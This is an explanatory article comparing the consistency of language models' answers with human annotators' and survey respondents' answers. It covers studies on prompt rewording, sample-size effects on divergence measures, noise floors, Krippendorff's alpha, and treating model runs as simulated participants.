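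The order of addition can matter because computers round their results. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and the total of 1,008 would round to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, so the differences are far smaller and matter only for near ties. The GPT models' rates seem high for rounding alone, so something else may have contributed, such as servers running slightly different versions of the model.

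A higher temperature doesn't always produce visible variation. Wu and Xiao tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in three situations at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. At each temperature, the model gave every time when it knew nothing about its partner and never gave after either of two kinds of negative report. Each test had 24 decisions, though, so a model that deviated 5 percent of the time would still show no deviation in about 29 percent of tests.

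## The same changes of wording given to annotators and models

When it was reset before every statement, Claude-3.5-Haiku repeated all its ratings in the CAPE personality questionnaire if the wording stayed the same, but rewording the statements cut its pairwise agreement to between 28 and 52 percent. People in the two-week retest, who read the same wording both times, repeated 58 percent of their answers to personality items. The model therefore looks more consistent than people when it gets identical questionnaires and less consistent when it gets reworded ones, but nobody knows how many answers people would have repeated after a rewording.

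Studies of how models react to wording often fill this gap with an assumption about people. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models survey questions with rewordings that earlier experiments had shown to shift people's answers. For example, people are less willing to say that a government should forbid something than that it should not allow it. The models also received questions with typos, which people were expected to read past, and other similar changes. That expectation is plausible, but people may understand a misspelt word and still answer differently, and a later experiment found typos that did shift people's answers.

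### Checking what people do with bad instructions

One assumption of this kind, that people would do much worse at a task if its instructions were misleading or irrelevant, has been tested directly. Webson and Pavlick relied on it in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, where they scored models on whether they could tell if one sentence followed from another. Some instructions asked for exactly that. Others were misleading, such as a question asking whether the first sentence was sports news, or irrelevant, such as a remark about boiling fish flakes for stock. The models did about equally well with all of them. Because Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would not, they took this as a reason to doubt that models use instructions as people do.

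Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave the same items to people and to four models. They collected 597 responses online, with at least three people for each of 194 items. Each person answered one test item, followed by four control items, so nobody could work out the task from earlier test items. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the misleading question and the original one had opposite answers, so a yes showed which question the person was answering.

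The table gives the share of answers that were right for the original question, as the median across instructions of each kind. A low score in the last column means the respondent followed the misleading instruction.

| Respondents | Proper instruction | Irrelevant remark | No instruction | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 71% | 67% | 30% |
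| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| T0++ | 83% | 71% | 79% | 60% |
| Flan-T5 | 92% | 54% | 50% | 80% |

The assumption held for misleading instructions, which people followed, but not for irrelevant remarks, which they ignored. Webson and colleagues also conclude that people do better with a proper instruction than with none, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 6, based on about 180 responses in one group and 72 in the other.

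These figures also show how a consistency score can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a researcher asked about one pair of sentences with a proper instruction and then with a misleading one, and the percentages above applied to that pair. A person's two answers would match with probability

0.78 × 0.27 + 0.22 × 0.73 = 0.37

For Flan-T5 the same calculation gives 0.75. The model would seem twice as consistent as a person because its answers depended less on what the researcher asked, but consistency across two instructions is desirable only if the instructions mean the same thing.

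### Identical changes for both

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) made the same changes to the instructions for annotators (people who label texts) and models. They used four tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, deciding whether a reply is ironic, and choosing the emotion a text conveys from 13 labels. For each task, they wrote a plain base question and many variants of it.

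They sorted the variants by the effect they expected on people. Neutral variants, which should make no significant difference, reverse the order of the labels, replace "rate" with "evaluate", misspell a word, or add capitals or punctuation. Sensitive variants, which should make a difference, replace the labels, add definitions, ask for a confidence score or an explanation, or add a phrase such as "Please be careful with your rating."

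The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B and Mistral-7B. Each gave 100 answers for every combination of text and wording, at a temperature of 0.6. Li and colleagues measured a variant's effect by how far it moved the distribution of answers from the one for the base question. Sensitive variants generally changed the models' answers more than neutral ones, and new labels changed them most. However, reordering the labels, a neutral variant, had a large effect, and adding emotional phrases, a sensitive one, had a small effect. Llama-3.3-70B was the most stable model on all four tasks.

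Because human answers cost money, the study with people covered only the offensiveness and emotion tasks. It used about a tenth of the texts and ten wordings per task, including the base question. Ten American annotators labelled each text under each wording. Each annotator labelled 20 texts plus two attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check.

The table shows which variants shifted people's answers significantly compared with the base question.

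| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | Yes (p < 0.05) | No |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | No | No |
| Typos in the labels | No | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| Different words as labels | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Seven-point scale | Yes (p < 0.001) | Not tested |
| Definitions | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
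| Request for a confidence score | Yes (p < 0.05) | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |
| Request to be careful | No | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Five of the nine variants shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and three of the nine shifted their emotion labels. Two of these eight shifts came from neutral variants that should have made no difference: the reversed labels for offensiveness and the typos for emotion. The abstract cites these same two changes when it describes people as less affected than models. A significant shift in people can still be smaller than the shift in models, but comparing the sizes is unreliable because ten human answers vary more by chance than a hundred model answers do.

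The typos in the two tasks were also very different. For offensiveness, the annotators saw labels with a letter missing, such as "very offensiv". For emotion, 12 of the 13 labels were misspelled, including "turst", "feer" and "shaem", and "pride" had become "pried", which is a different English word. An annotator who hesitates over "turst" may well pick another label. So the results don't support a general claim either way about whether typos affect people's answers. The effect of a typo depends on how it changes the word and on whether people have to choose that word as their answer.

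### How strong the significance tests are

With 18 comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, about one would be significant by chance even if no variant had any effect. Three of the eight significant results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, including the one for reversed labels. The comparisons for each task also share one set of answers to the base question. If the annotators who got that question happened to be unusually harsh, all nine variants would appear to make people milder.

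For each variant, Li and colleagues compared the two sets of ten answers for every text, added up the chi-squared statistics and checked whether the total was larger than chance would produce. This test treats the texts as independent, but each annotator labelled 20 texts, and someone who finds one insult harmless will probably find the next one harmless too. If the same people labelled the same set of 20 texts, one lenient group would raise the statistic for all 20.

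Suppose the statistics for texts within such a set correlate at only 0.05. The variance of the total is then larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

and its standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent would then have a real rate of about 12 percent, and one with a nominal rate of 1 percent would have a real rate of about 5 percent. The 0.05 is an invented figure, but it shows that a weak dependence is enough to put the marginal results in doubt. The shifts from different labels and from the seven-point scale would be the most likely to survive.

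There are also too few answers here for the chi-squared approximation, which works best when the expected count for each label is at least about five. Ten answers average two per label across five offensiveness labels, and less than one across 13 emotions. Researchers could avoid both problems by randomly shuffling whole annotators between the base question and the variant thousands of times, and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

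### Choosing variants by their effect on models

The offensiveness question had 42 variants, and people saw nine of them. Li and colleagues chose six of the nine based on the models' results. From each category, they took the variants that changed the models' answers most and least, and one in the middle. They chose the other three because those variants notably changed the instructions for people.

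Picking the variants with the lowest, middle and highest effects on models is a sensible way to cover a wide range on a small budget, but it treats people and models differently. Suppose the variants' effects are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both people and models, but a variant's effect on models is unrelated to its effect on people. The three chosen variants then have effects of about 0, 0.5 and 1 on models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For people, the same three variants are effectively a random sample, and the standard deviation of their effects is typically about 0.29. Models would seem much more sensitive to the choice of variant, even though the full set of effects is spread identically for both.

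The actual difference in spread was larger than that (0.14 for the models' divergences and 0.03 for people's), so selection can't be the whole explanation. Selection still limits what we can learn about people from the nine variants. A harmless-looking change that barely affects models but does affect people would probably not have been chosen, unless it was the variant with the smallest effect on models or one of the three picked for other reasons. The request to be careful comes close to such a case, since it shifted people's emotion labels significantly and affected the models much less.

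To avoid the problem, researchers could draw the variants at random from the full list, or choose them before testing either the people or the models. They could also use rewordings from survey research, but many of these were first noticed for their effect on people, so using only those would bias the comparison against people instead.

### Different people for each wording

Each annotator saw only one wording per task. Psychologists call this a between-subject design, whereas in a within-subject design each person sees several versions. The between-subject design removes the memory problem, since nobody answers the same question twice. But it measures how a population's answers shift, which can differ greatly from how often individual people would change their answers.

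Suppose 60 percent of people label a text "joy" and 40 percent label it "fear". After a rewording, 40 percent of a different group choose "joy" and 60 percent choose "fear". These figures could mean that 20 percent of people would switch from joy to fear and the rest would keep their answer, but they would also result if everyone switched. If the split were 50 to 50 under both wordings, the study would show no shift, even if everyone would change their answer.

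A shift in a model's answers means something different from a shift in the annotators' answers. The same model answers each wording 100 times, starting afresh each time, so a shift is a change in one respondent's distribution of answers. The human figures combine variation within each person with differences between people.

A within-subject design, in which the same people see both wordings, would show how often individuals change their answers, but people might remember what they said the first time. If they repeated half of their earlier answers from memory, the rewording would appear to have half its real effect. Researchers would also need a comparison group that sees identical wording twice. Without one, they would attribute all of a person's inconsistency to the rewording, when most of it might have occurred anyway.

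People have another advantage, which neither design removes. An annotator who labels 22 texts under the same instruction may stop reading it after the third, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, while a model processes the full instruction every time. Someone who no longer reads the question can't react to a synonym in it. This may partly explain why small changes to the question affected people so little, while changes to the labels, which annotators must look at to answer, affected them more. Webson and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person a single test item, but this required a new participant for every answer.

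### When new labels ask a new question

Several of the variants that changed people's answers most also change the meaning of the question, so they aren't really perturbations. In the emotion task, the variant that produced the largest shift replaced "sadness" with "grief", "anger" with "fury" and "fear" with "terror". A text about a cancelled holiday may be sad, but few people would call it an expression of grief, so an annotator who switches to another label has understood the words correctly.

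The offensiveness labels have the same problem. In one variant, the top of the scale changed from "very offensive" to "extreme", and a crude joke can be very offensive without being extreme.

The seven-point scale also makes answers harder to compare. An annotator who finds a text as offensive as a text can be would choose the fifth of five labels under the base question and 7 on the new scale. If a researcher matches the options by position, starting from the mildest, these count as different answers, and options 6 and 7 have no counterpart in the base question. A test that compares how often people use each option will therefore show a shift even if no one's opinion has changed. The researcher could instead convert both scales to a range from 0 to 1, or check only whether people rank the texts in the same order.

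Definitions are a less clear case because they can change the meaning of a label, but they can also tell annotators what the researcher meant all along. Excluding definitions and new labels leaves 13 of the 18 comparisons, four of which are significant. Of the five excluded comparisons, four are significant. Most of the changes that kept the meaning therefore had no detectable effect on people, although with only ten answers per text the study could have missed small effects.

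Li and colleagues also found that people's and models' answer distributions were more alike when both were given the same wording than when the wording differed. This supports using matched perturbations, but part of the effect comes from the number of answer options. The effect was particularly clear for the seven-point scale, and a model that answers on a seven-point scale can't closely match people who choose among five labels.

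### Detailed instructions and newer models

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and the base questions were one sentence long. Both probably made the models look less stable than current ones would with fuller instructions. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had four models decide whether a chat message in an economics experiment contained a promise and how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed. They gave the models either a one-line description of the categories or the full codebook, the detailed rules that researchers write for human annotators. They then changed the layout, for example by turning bullet lists into prose.

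The accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest model whose size is public, differed significantly between layouts in 6 of 12 comparisons with the one-line description and in none with the full codebook. For GPT 5.4, the numbers were 3 and 1. Translating the codebook into Turkish or German and back into English changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all four models, as long as the prompt contained no worked examples. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording mostly results from vague prompts or small models, and they suggest that researchers use stability under rewording as a sign that a prompt is detailed enough.

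A model can keep the same accuracy without being consistent, though. The study used McNemar's test, which takes the texts that a model labels correctly under only one of two prompts and checks whether one prompt gives the right label more often. Suppose a new layout turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones in a set of 1,000 messages. The test would find no difference, although the model changed its answer on a tenth of the messages. The human annotators used the codebook only in its original form, so the study doesn't show whether a new layout would have affected them.

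### Disagreement on ambiguous texts

A model may switch labels when the prompt changes because the instruction is vague or because the text is ambiguous. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, examined whether models switch most on the texts that also divide people. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently, without discussing difficult cases. One task was to decide whether a passage from a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security threat. One passage that divided coders describes global warming as a danger to the survival of an island people but never mentions conflict or security. The codebook lists such existential threats as borderline.

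Seven open models labelled the same texts with 64 different prompts each. The researchers built the prompts from six parts, such as a definition of the topic, the classification rules and a request to reason step by step. Each part could be present or absent, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. They measured disagreement across prompts by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that lead to a yes. For two possible answers this is simply 1 minus pairwise agreement, because

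p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

The following table converts their figures for the seven studies in which the human coders agreed best.

| Model | Pairwise agreement across prompts, coders unanimous | Pairwise agreement across prompts, coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.7% | 83.9% |
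| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.9% | 83.5% |

Six of the seven models were clearly less consistent on the texts that the coders disagreed about, and the same was true in the other seven studies. Mistral 7B, the exception, was about equally inconsistent on both kinds of text.

This makes it harder to call every switch an error. If trained people read a passage in two ways, a model that switches between those readings when the prompt changes may give them nearly equal probability for the same reason. The 64 prompts also differ in the information they provide. Some include the classification rules and others don't, and changing a label in light of a new rule can be correct.

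But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the switching in these seven studies. The coders were unanimous on 565 of the 700 texts, so even a low rate of disagreement across prompts on those texts produces many disagreements. Multiplying each rate by the number of texts shows that, for the six models that follow the pattern, between 51 and 69 percent of all disagreement across prompts fell on these texts. In the other seven studies, where coders split more often, the share was between 34 and 48 percent.

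Some of those unanimous texts were probably ambiguous too. If each of three coders has an 80 percent chance of saying yes to a text, all three will agree 52 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). So unanimity among three people is weak evidence that a text has only one reasonable label, and the percentages above overstate how much of the switching happened on clear texts.

Random sampling may also account for part of the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues ran each model ten times with an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts that split the coders and on 11 percent of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2.0 and 0.9 percent. Gemma's disagreement across prompts must therefore come almost entirely from the prompts, while GPT-OSS might have given different labels to many of the same texts even with an unchanged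 prompt. A researcher studying the effect of a rewording should first measure how often the model changes its answer when the wording stays the same, just as a human study needs a group that gets identical wording twice.

The coders worked with one prompt per text, so the result concerns which texts are difficult and doesn't show how people would react to the 64 prompts. In one of the 14 studies, however, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook, and both the coders and the models used it to label the texts again. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the newer models also agreed more with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B agreed less, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to apply. The human improvement may not carry over to other annotators, because the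 three coders had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts.

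## Comparing a few human answers with many model answers

For each text and wording, Li and colleagues collected ten answers from people and a hundred from each model. This imbalance affects the results even when people and models answer the same questions. Extra answers can make the same respondent look more or less consistent, depending on which score the researcher uses.

### Ten identical answers

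In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could predict the results of business research. They asked it whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They ran every prompt ten times with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and ten times with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

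| Ten answers to one hypothesis | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| All identical (sum of the above) | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

In 2025, ChatGPT gave ten identical answers for 87 percent of the statements, including those it got wrong all ten times. Petrova (2026) reports this figure as 73 percent in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, a news article about the study, but that is the share of statements ChatGPT got right all ten times.

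Even 87 percent understates how often ChatGPT repeated itself, because a single deviating answer is enough to make a set of ten count as inconsistent. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and most of these can match in a mixed set:

| Split of the ten answers | Matching pairs | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 45 | 100% |
| 9–1 | 36 | 80% |
| 8–2 | 29 | 64% |
| 7–3 | 24 | 53% |
| 6–4 | 21 | 47% |
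| 5–5 | 20 | 44% |

In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, a press release, Cicek mentions "several cases" that split five to five. The article doesn't report how many hypotheses had each split, but every mixed set must fall between 44 and 80 percent. Pairwise agreement in 2025 was therefore at least

0.868 + 0.132 × 0.44 = 0.93

and at most

0.868 + 0.132 × 0.80 = 0.97

For 2024, the same calculation gives 89 to 96 percent. If ChatGPT had given identical answers to only 73 percent of the hypotheses in 2025, the range would have been 85 to 95 percent.

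People in a retest answer each question only twice, so researchers can only measure their pairwise agreement. On the yes/no questions in the two-week retest, people gave the same answer 88.4 percent of the time. They look slightly more consistent than ChatGPT if a researcher uses 87 percent as its score, much more consistent with 73 percent, and less consistent with the correct range of 93 to 97 percent. The choice of score can therefore reverse the ranking, but none of these comparisons settles who is more consistent, because people were reporting their own views and circumstances while ChatGPT was predicting research findings.

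The share of identical sets also falls as the number of runs grows. For a yes/no question, if p is the probability of the favoured answer, n answers are all identical with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability of the favoured answer | 2 answers | 3 answers | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 91% | 86% | 60% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 73% | 35% | 0% |
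| 0.80 | 68% | 52% | 11% | 0% |

Mr. Brown, in the last row, would give the same answer both times in 68 percent of pairs but give ten identical answers only 11 percent of the time.

Researchers can't convert a human retest into a score for ten answers either, because that score depends on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. Suppose people with no memory of their earlier answers gave the same answer twice on 88.4 percent of the yes/no questions. If they were equally inconsistent on every question, they would give ten identical answers 53 percent of the time. If they answered 23 percent of the questions at random and always gave the same answer to the rest, they would do so 77 percent of the time.

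Cicek and colleagues don't state whether each repeat began a new conversation. In 2024, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 75 to 78 percent across the ten repeats, which is more variation than chance would normally produce (p = 0.002). As in the grammar study, earlier answers in the conversation or an update to the model may have contributed to this variation. In 2025 the variation was not significant (p = 0.086).

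### A coefficient that survives extra runs

Other studies use a score that stays about the same however many times the model answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, examined language models that judge texts written by other models. In one task, a model reads a news article and a summary and decides whether the summary contains factual errors. Three open models judged the same texts three times, with the same prompt and settings. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues used for agreement between different coders:

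alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

When labels have no order, the observed disagreement is the share of pairs of answers to the same text that differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if the researcher paired answers at random from the whole dataset. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to five runs on this task and up to ten in initial experiments, and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on alpha.

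Alpha does not systematically rise or fall with the number of runs, because it averages over pairs of answers. A pair drawn from ten runs is no more likely to disagree than a pair drawn from three, so extra runs only make the estimate more precise. If Qwen 3 used the two labels equally often, the expected disagreement would be 0.5, and an alpha of 0.79 would mean that about 11 percent of pairs differed. Qwen 3 would then give the same answer in all three runs on 84 percent of the texts. With ten runs, the share of texts with identical answers would drop to between 56 and 79 percent, while alpha would stay at 0.79.

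In a second task, the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3 percent of cases, so any two runs agreed, on average, in between 61 and 74 percent of cases.

Alpha also corrects for chance agreement, which matters when a model has a strong bias. ChatGPT recognised only 16.4 percent of the unsupported hypotheses in 2025, so it called most hypotheses true whether or not the evidence supported them. If 80 percent of all the hypotheses were supported, ChatGPT's overall accuracy of 80 percent would mean that it said "true" about 93 percent of the time. Its answers to two unrelated hypotheses would then match 88 percent of the time, and its pairwise agreement of 93 to 97 percent would correspond to an alpha of only 0.4 to 0.8. Because of this correction, alpha depends on the mix of questions, so two alphas are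 comparable only if they come from similar material.

Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't compare the models' alphas with people's because the datasets don't include repeated ratings by the same person. They recommend that researchers start collecting such ratings.

Extra runs can also make a model look more consistent if a researcher combines them before scoring. Mr. Brown says yes 80 percent of the time, so two independent answers from him would agree in 68 percent of cases. The majority of three such answers would be yes 90 percent of the time, and two of these majorities would agree in 81 percent of cases. Combining runs can also be useful, as when a majority vote over three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy on the summaries from 79.4 to 80.6 percent. But a fair comparison would use the majority of three answers from the same person.

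### Measuring a shift between two sets of answers

The study by Li and colleagues raises a related problem. They compared whole distributions of answers before and after a change of wording, and reported an average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) of 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

To calculate the divergence between two distributions P and Q, a researcher first averages them. If rᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 is the average probability of label i, then

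divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no label in common. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1. Some researchers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance.

Suppose six of ten people label a text "joy" and four label it "fear". Another ten people read a reworded instruction, and four choose "joy" and six choose "fear". The divergence between the two groups is 0.020, and its square root is 0.14. But two groups of ten would often differ this much even if they read the same instruction. The noise floor is the average difference that two samples would show by chance alone.

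Li and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller human samples probably raised the human figure, and they call for better calibration, but they don't calculate a noise floor. The following estimate, which is not from their study, assumes two independent samples of n and m answers from the same distribution over K labels.

1. When two distributions are close, the divergence is approximately Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (8rᵢ).
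2. If label i has a true probability of tᵢ, the squared difference between its shares in the two samples averages tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)(1/n + 1/m).
3. Dividing by tᵢ leaves (1 − tᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). The terms 1 − tᵢ add up to K − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1.

The result is

noise floor ≈ (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m) / 8

| Samples | Labels | Noise floor | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
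| Two of 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Two of 10 | 13 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Two of 100 | 13 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

### How much of the human figure is noise

Correcting 0.32 and 0.22 for the noise floors for five labels leaves different amounts depending on whether those figures are divergences or square roots of divergences. For square roots, the calculation squares the figure, subtracts the floor and takes the root again.

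| If the reported figures are | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Divergences | 0.32 − 0.10 = 0.22 | 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21 |
| Square roots | √(0.32² − 0.10) = 0.05 | √(0.22² − 0.01) = 0.20 |

In the first case, the wording affected people and models about equally. In the second, nearly all of the human figure is noise.

The paper calls the figures divergences and doesn't mention a square root, but its significance tests suggest that they are square roots of divergences. For two samples of ten, the chi-squared statistic is approximately 40 times the divergence. Li and colleagues report this statistic summed over all texts for each variant, and the totals average 590 for offensiveness and 454 for emotion. People labelled about a tenth of the texts, roughly 150 for offensiveness and 115 for emotion, so the average is a little under 4 per text in both tasks. That corresponds to a divergence of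 about 0.10, whose square root is 0.31, close to the reported 0.32. A likely explanation is the software, since the "jensenshannon" function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root.

The raw averages rank people above models almost certainly because of sample size. At least one change of wording did affect people, though. For the emotion variant with different words as labels, the chi-squared total was 767, while the six emotion variants without a significant effect averaged 397. The excess corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, or 0.28 as a square root.

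Like the chi-squared test, the approximation is unreliable with so few answers per label. It treats rare labels as if they added as much noise as common ones. For two samples of ten, a label with a probability of 1 percent adds 0.025 to the calculated floor, but its real contribution is about 0.006, because usually nobody chooses it. The formula fails for the emotion task, where it gives a floor of 0.55 as a square root, far above the reported average. If only three of the thirteen emotions are plausible for a text, a better value is (3 − 1) × 0.2 / 8 = 0.05, or 0.22 as a square root.

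The models' real floor, expressed as a square root, is probably also below 0.10, because a model that gives the same label every time produces no sampling noise. An average of square roots is also slightly lower than the square root of the average, so the 0.05 that remains for people is approximate.

Noise also distorts the evidence that Li and colleagues rely on most. They conclude that people are less sensitive to the instructions because the human figures vary little between variants, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.14 for models. But a high noise floor compresses such differences. If the real shift and the noise simply add up before the square root, five labels give these results:

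| Real shift (divergence) | Square root without noise | With two samples of 10 | With two samples of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Increasing the real shift from 0 to 0.04 raises the human figure by about 0.06 and the model's by 0.12. People may still be less sensitive than these models, but comparing the two standard deviations exaggerates the difference.

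### Correcting for unequal samples

The simplest remedy is to draw equal subsamples. A researcher picks ten of the model's hundred answers for each wording, calculates the divergence, repeats this a few thousand times with new draws and averages the results. With ten answers per wording, the models' average of 0.22 could have risen to as much as 0.37, above the human 0.32. Pairwise agreement applies the same idea with subsamples of two, so it suits comparisons with a human retest.

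Subsamples of the same size aren't always equally noisy. If a model always gives the same label while people are divided, only the people's answers will vary by chance, even with ten answers each.

A permutation test can also estimate the noise for each respondent and text. It shuffles whole annotators or model runs between the two wordings, and the average divergence between the shuffled groups estimates the noise floor without requiring large counts. In the joy and fear example, the shuffled groups diverge by 0.027 on average, which is more than the observed 0.020. In 66 percent of shuffles, the groups differ at least as much as the real ones, so there is no evidence of a shift.

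The researcher can then correct for bias by subtracting the estimated floor from the observed divergence. The subtraction has to come before taking any square root. Some corrected values will be negative, because chance differences are sometimes smaller than average. The researcher should keep these negative values when averaging over texts, since replacing them with zero would push the average up again.

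Pairwise agreement needs a similar correction if a researcher calculates it by squaring observed proportions. If A is the true agreement, this method gives an average of

A + (1 − A)/n

for n answers. With two answers, Mr. Brown would score 0.84 instead of 0.68, while a model with the same answer distribution and a hundred answers would score 0.683. The extra amount comes from counting each answer as agreeing with itself. Counting only pairs of separate answers, as in the table of 45 pairs, removes the bias.

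These corrections remove a systematic error, but the result still depends on which people and questions happened to be in the study. A researcher can show this uncertainty with a bootstrap. The computer draws a new set of people and a new set of questions from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the scores form an interval. If the score is a divergence, the researcher has to correct for noise within each draw, because resampling adds more noise.

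Resampling should draw whole articles, so that related questions stay together. The 719 hypotheses came from 127 articles, or nearly six per article. If the hypotheses were unrelated, the margin of error for the share of identical sets in 2025 would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. If results within an article correlate at 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, the margin grows to about 3 points.

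### Why more runs don't replace people or questions

Additional runs show more precisely how a model answers the chosen questions, but they say nothing about other questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to half of all questions of some kind and tosses a coin on the other half, so that its true pairwise agreement is 75 percent. A researcher tests it on a random selection of them:

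| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 40 | ±19 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | ±11 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | ±6 points |

A thousand answers per question show exactly which of the twenty questions the model is unsure about. But those twenty might happen to include seven such questions or thirteen, which would give an agreement of 82.5 or 67.5 percent. Asking each of 200 questions twice gives a more precise estimate of agreement with a fiftieth of the answers.

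On the human side, the number of people sets a similar limit. Suppose that the human figure has a standard error of 5 points, the model's has one of 3, and the two errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(5² + 3²) = 5.8

Even if unlimited runs reduced the model's standard error to zero, the standard error of the difference would still be 5 points. A thousand extra answers from the model would not show whether the ten annotators were unusually harsh.

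## Many runs of one model treated as many participants

A survey that asks a thousand people a question once shows how opinions are spread across a population. Researchers have copied this design by running one language model a thousand times and treating each run as a participant. The two datasets look the same, but the first shows variation between people and the second shows variation between runs of one model, so comparing their spread can make the less consistent of the two look more consistent.

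### Fourteen psychology studies put to GPT-3.5

In the Many Labs 2 project, psychologists repeated 28 published studies with thousands of participants. For *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran 14 of these studies on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They collected about 1,000 runs per study, 14,276 in all. Each run started afresh and used a temperature of 1, and in the main experiment the prompt didn't describe a person for the model to imitate.

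The researchers could analyse only eight of the studies as planned. Three of the eight gave the same result as the original study, compared with four when Many Labs 2 repeated them with people. In the other six, the model gave nearly the same answer in every run to a question that the analysis depended on. One of these studies compares the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but the model answered "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and never answered "liberal". In another, the model chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs, while people were almost evenly divided.

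The model answered questions of opinion as uniformly as if they had correct answers, which Park, Schoenegger and Zhu call the "correct answer" effect. They counted an answer as "correct" if the model gave it in at least 99 percent of runs, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They suggest that the effect could come from the training text, later fine-tuning or filters around the model, but they couldn't test these explanations.

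When they reversed the order of the options, on six of nine questions at least 90 percent of runs still gave the "correct" answer. The answer about politics flipped, with 1,023 of 1,030 runs now choosing "strongly liberal". In both orders, the model picked the last option on the list. Two runs therefore agreed on this question about 99 percent of the time if they saw the options in the same order, and almost never if they saw them in different orders.

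That near-total uniformity came from a model that is now several generations old. Newer models can still narrow the spread of answers, but by less. When Park and colleagues, a different team, simulated 1,052 Americans with Claude Opus 5.5, the standard deviation of the answers was 70 percent of the human figure when the simulations were based only on demographics, and 87 percent when they were based on interviews and survey answers.

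### Effect sizes from runs and from people

Too little spread also distorts the results that researchers can analyse. In one Many Labs study, participants rate the generosity of someone who gives either an expensive scarf or a cheap coat. The coat costs more than the scarf, but people rated the scarf giver as more generous by 0.89 points, and GPT-3.5 runs did so by 1.98 points.

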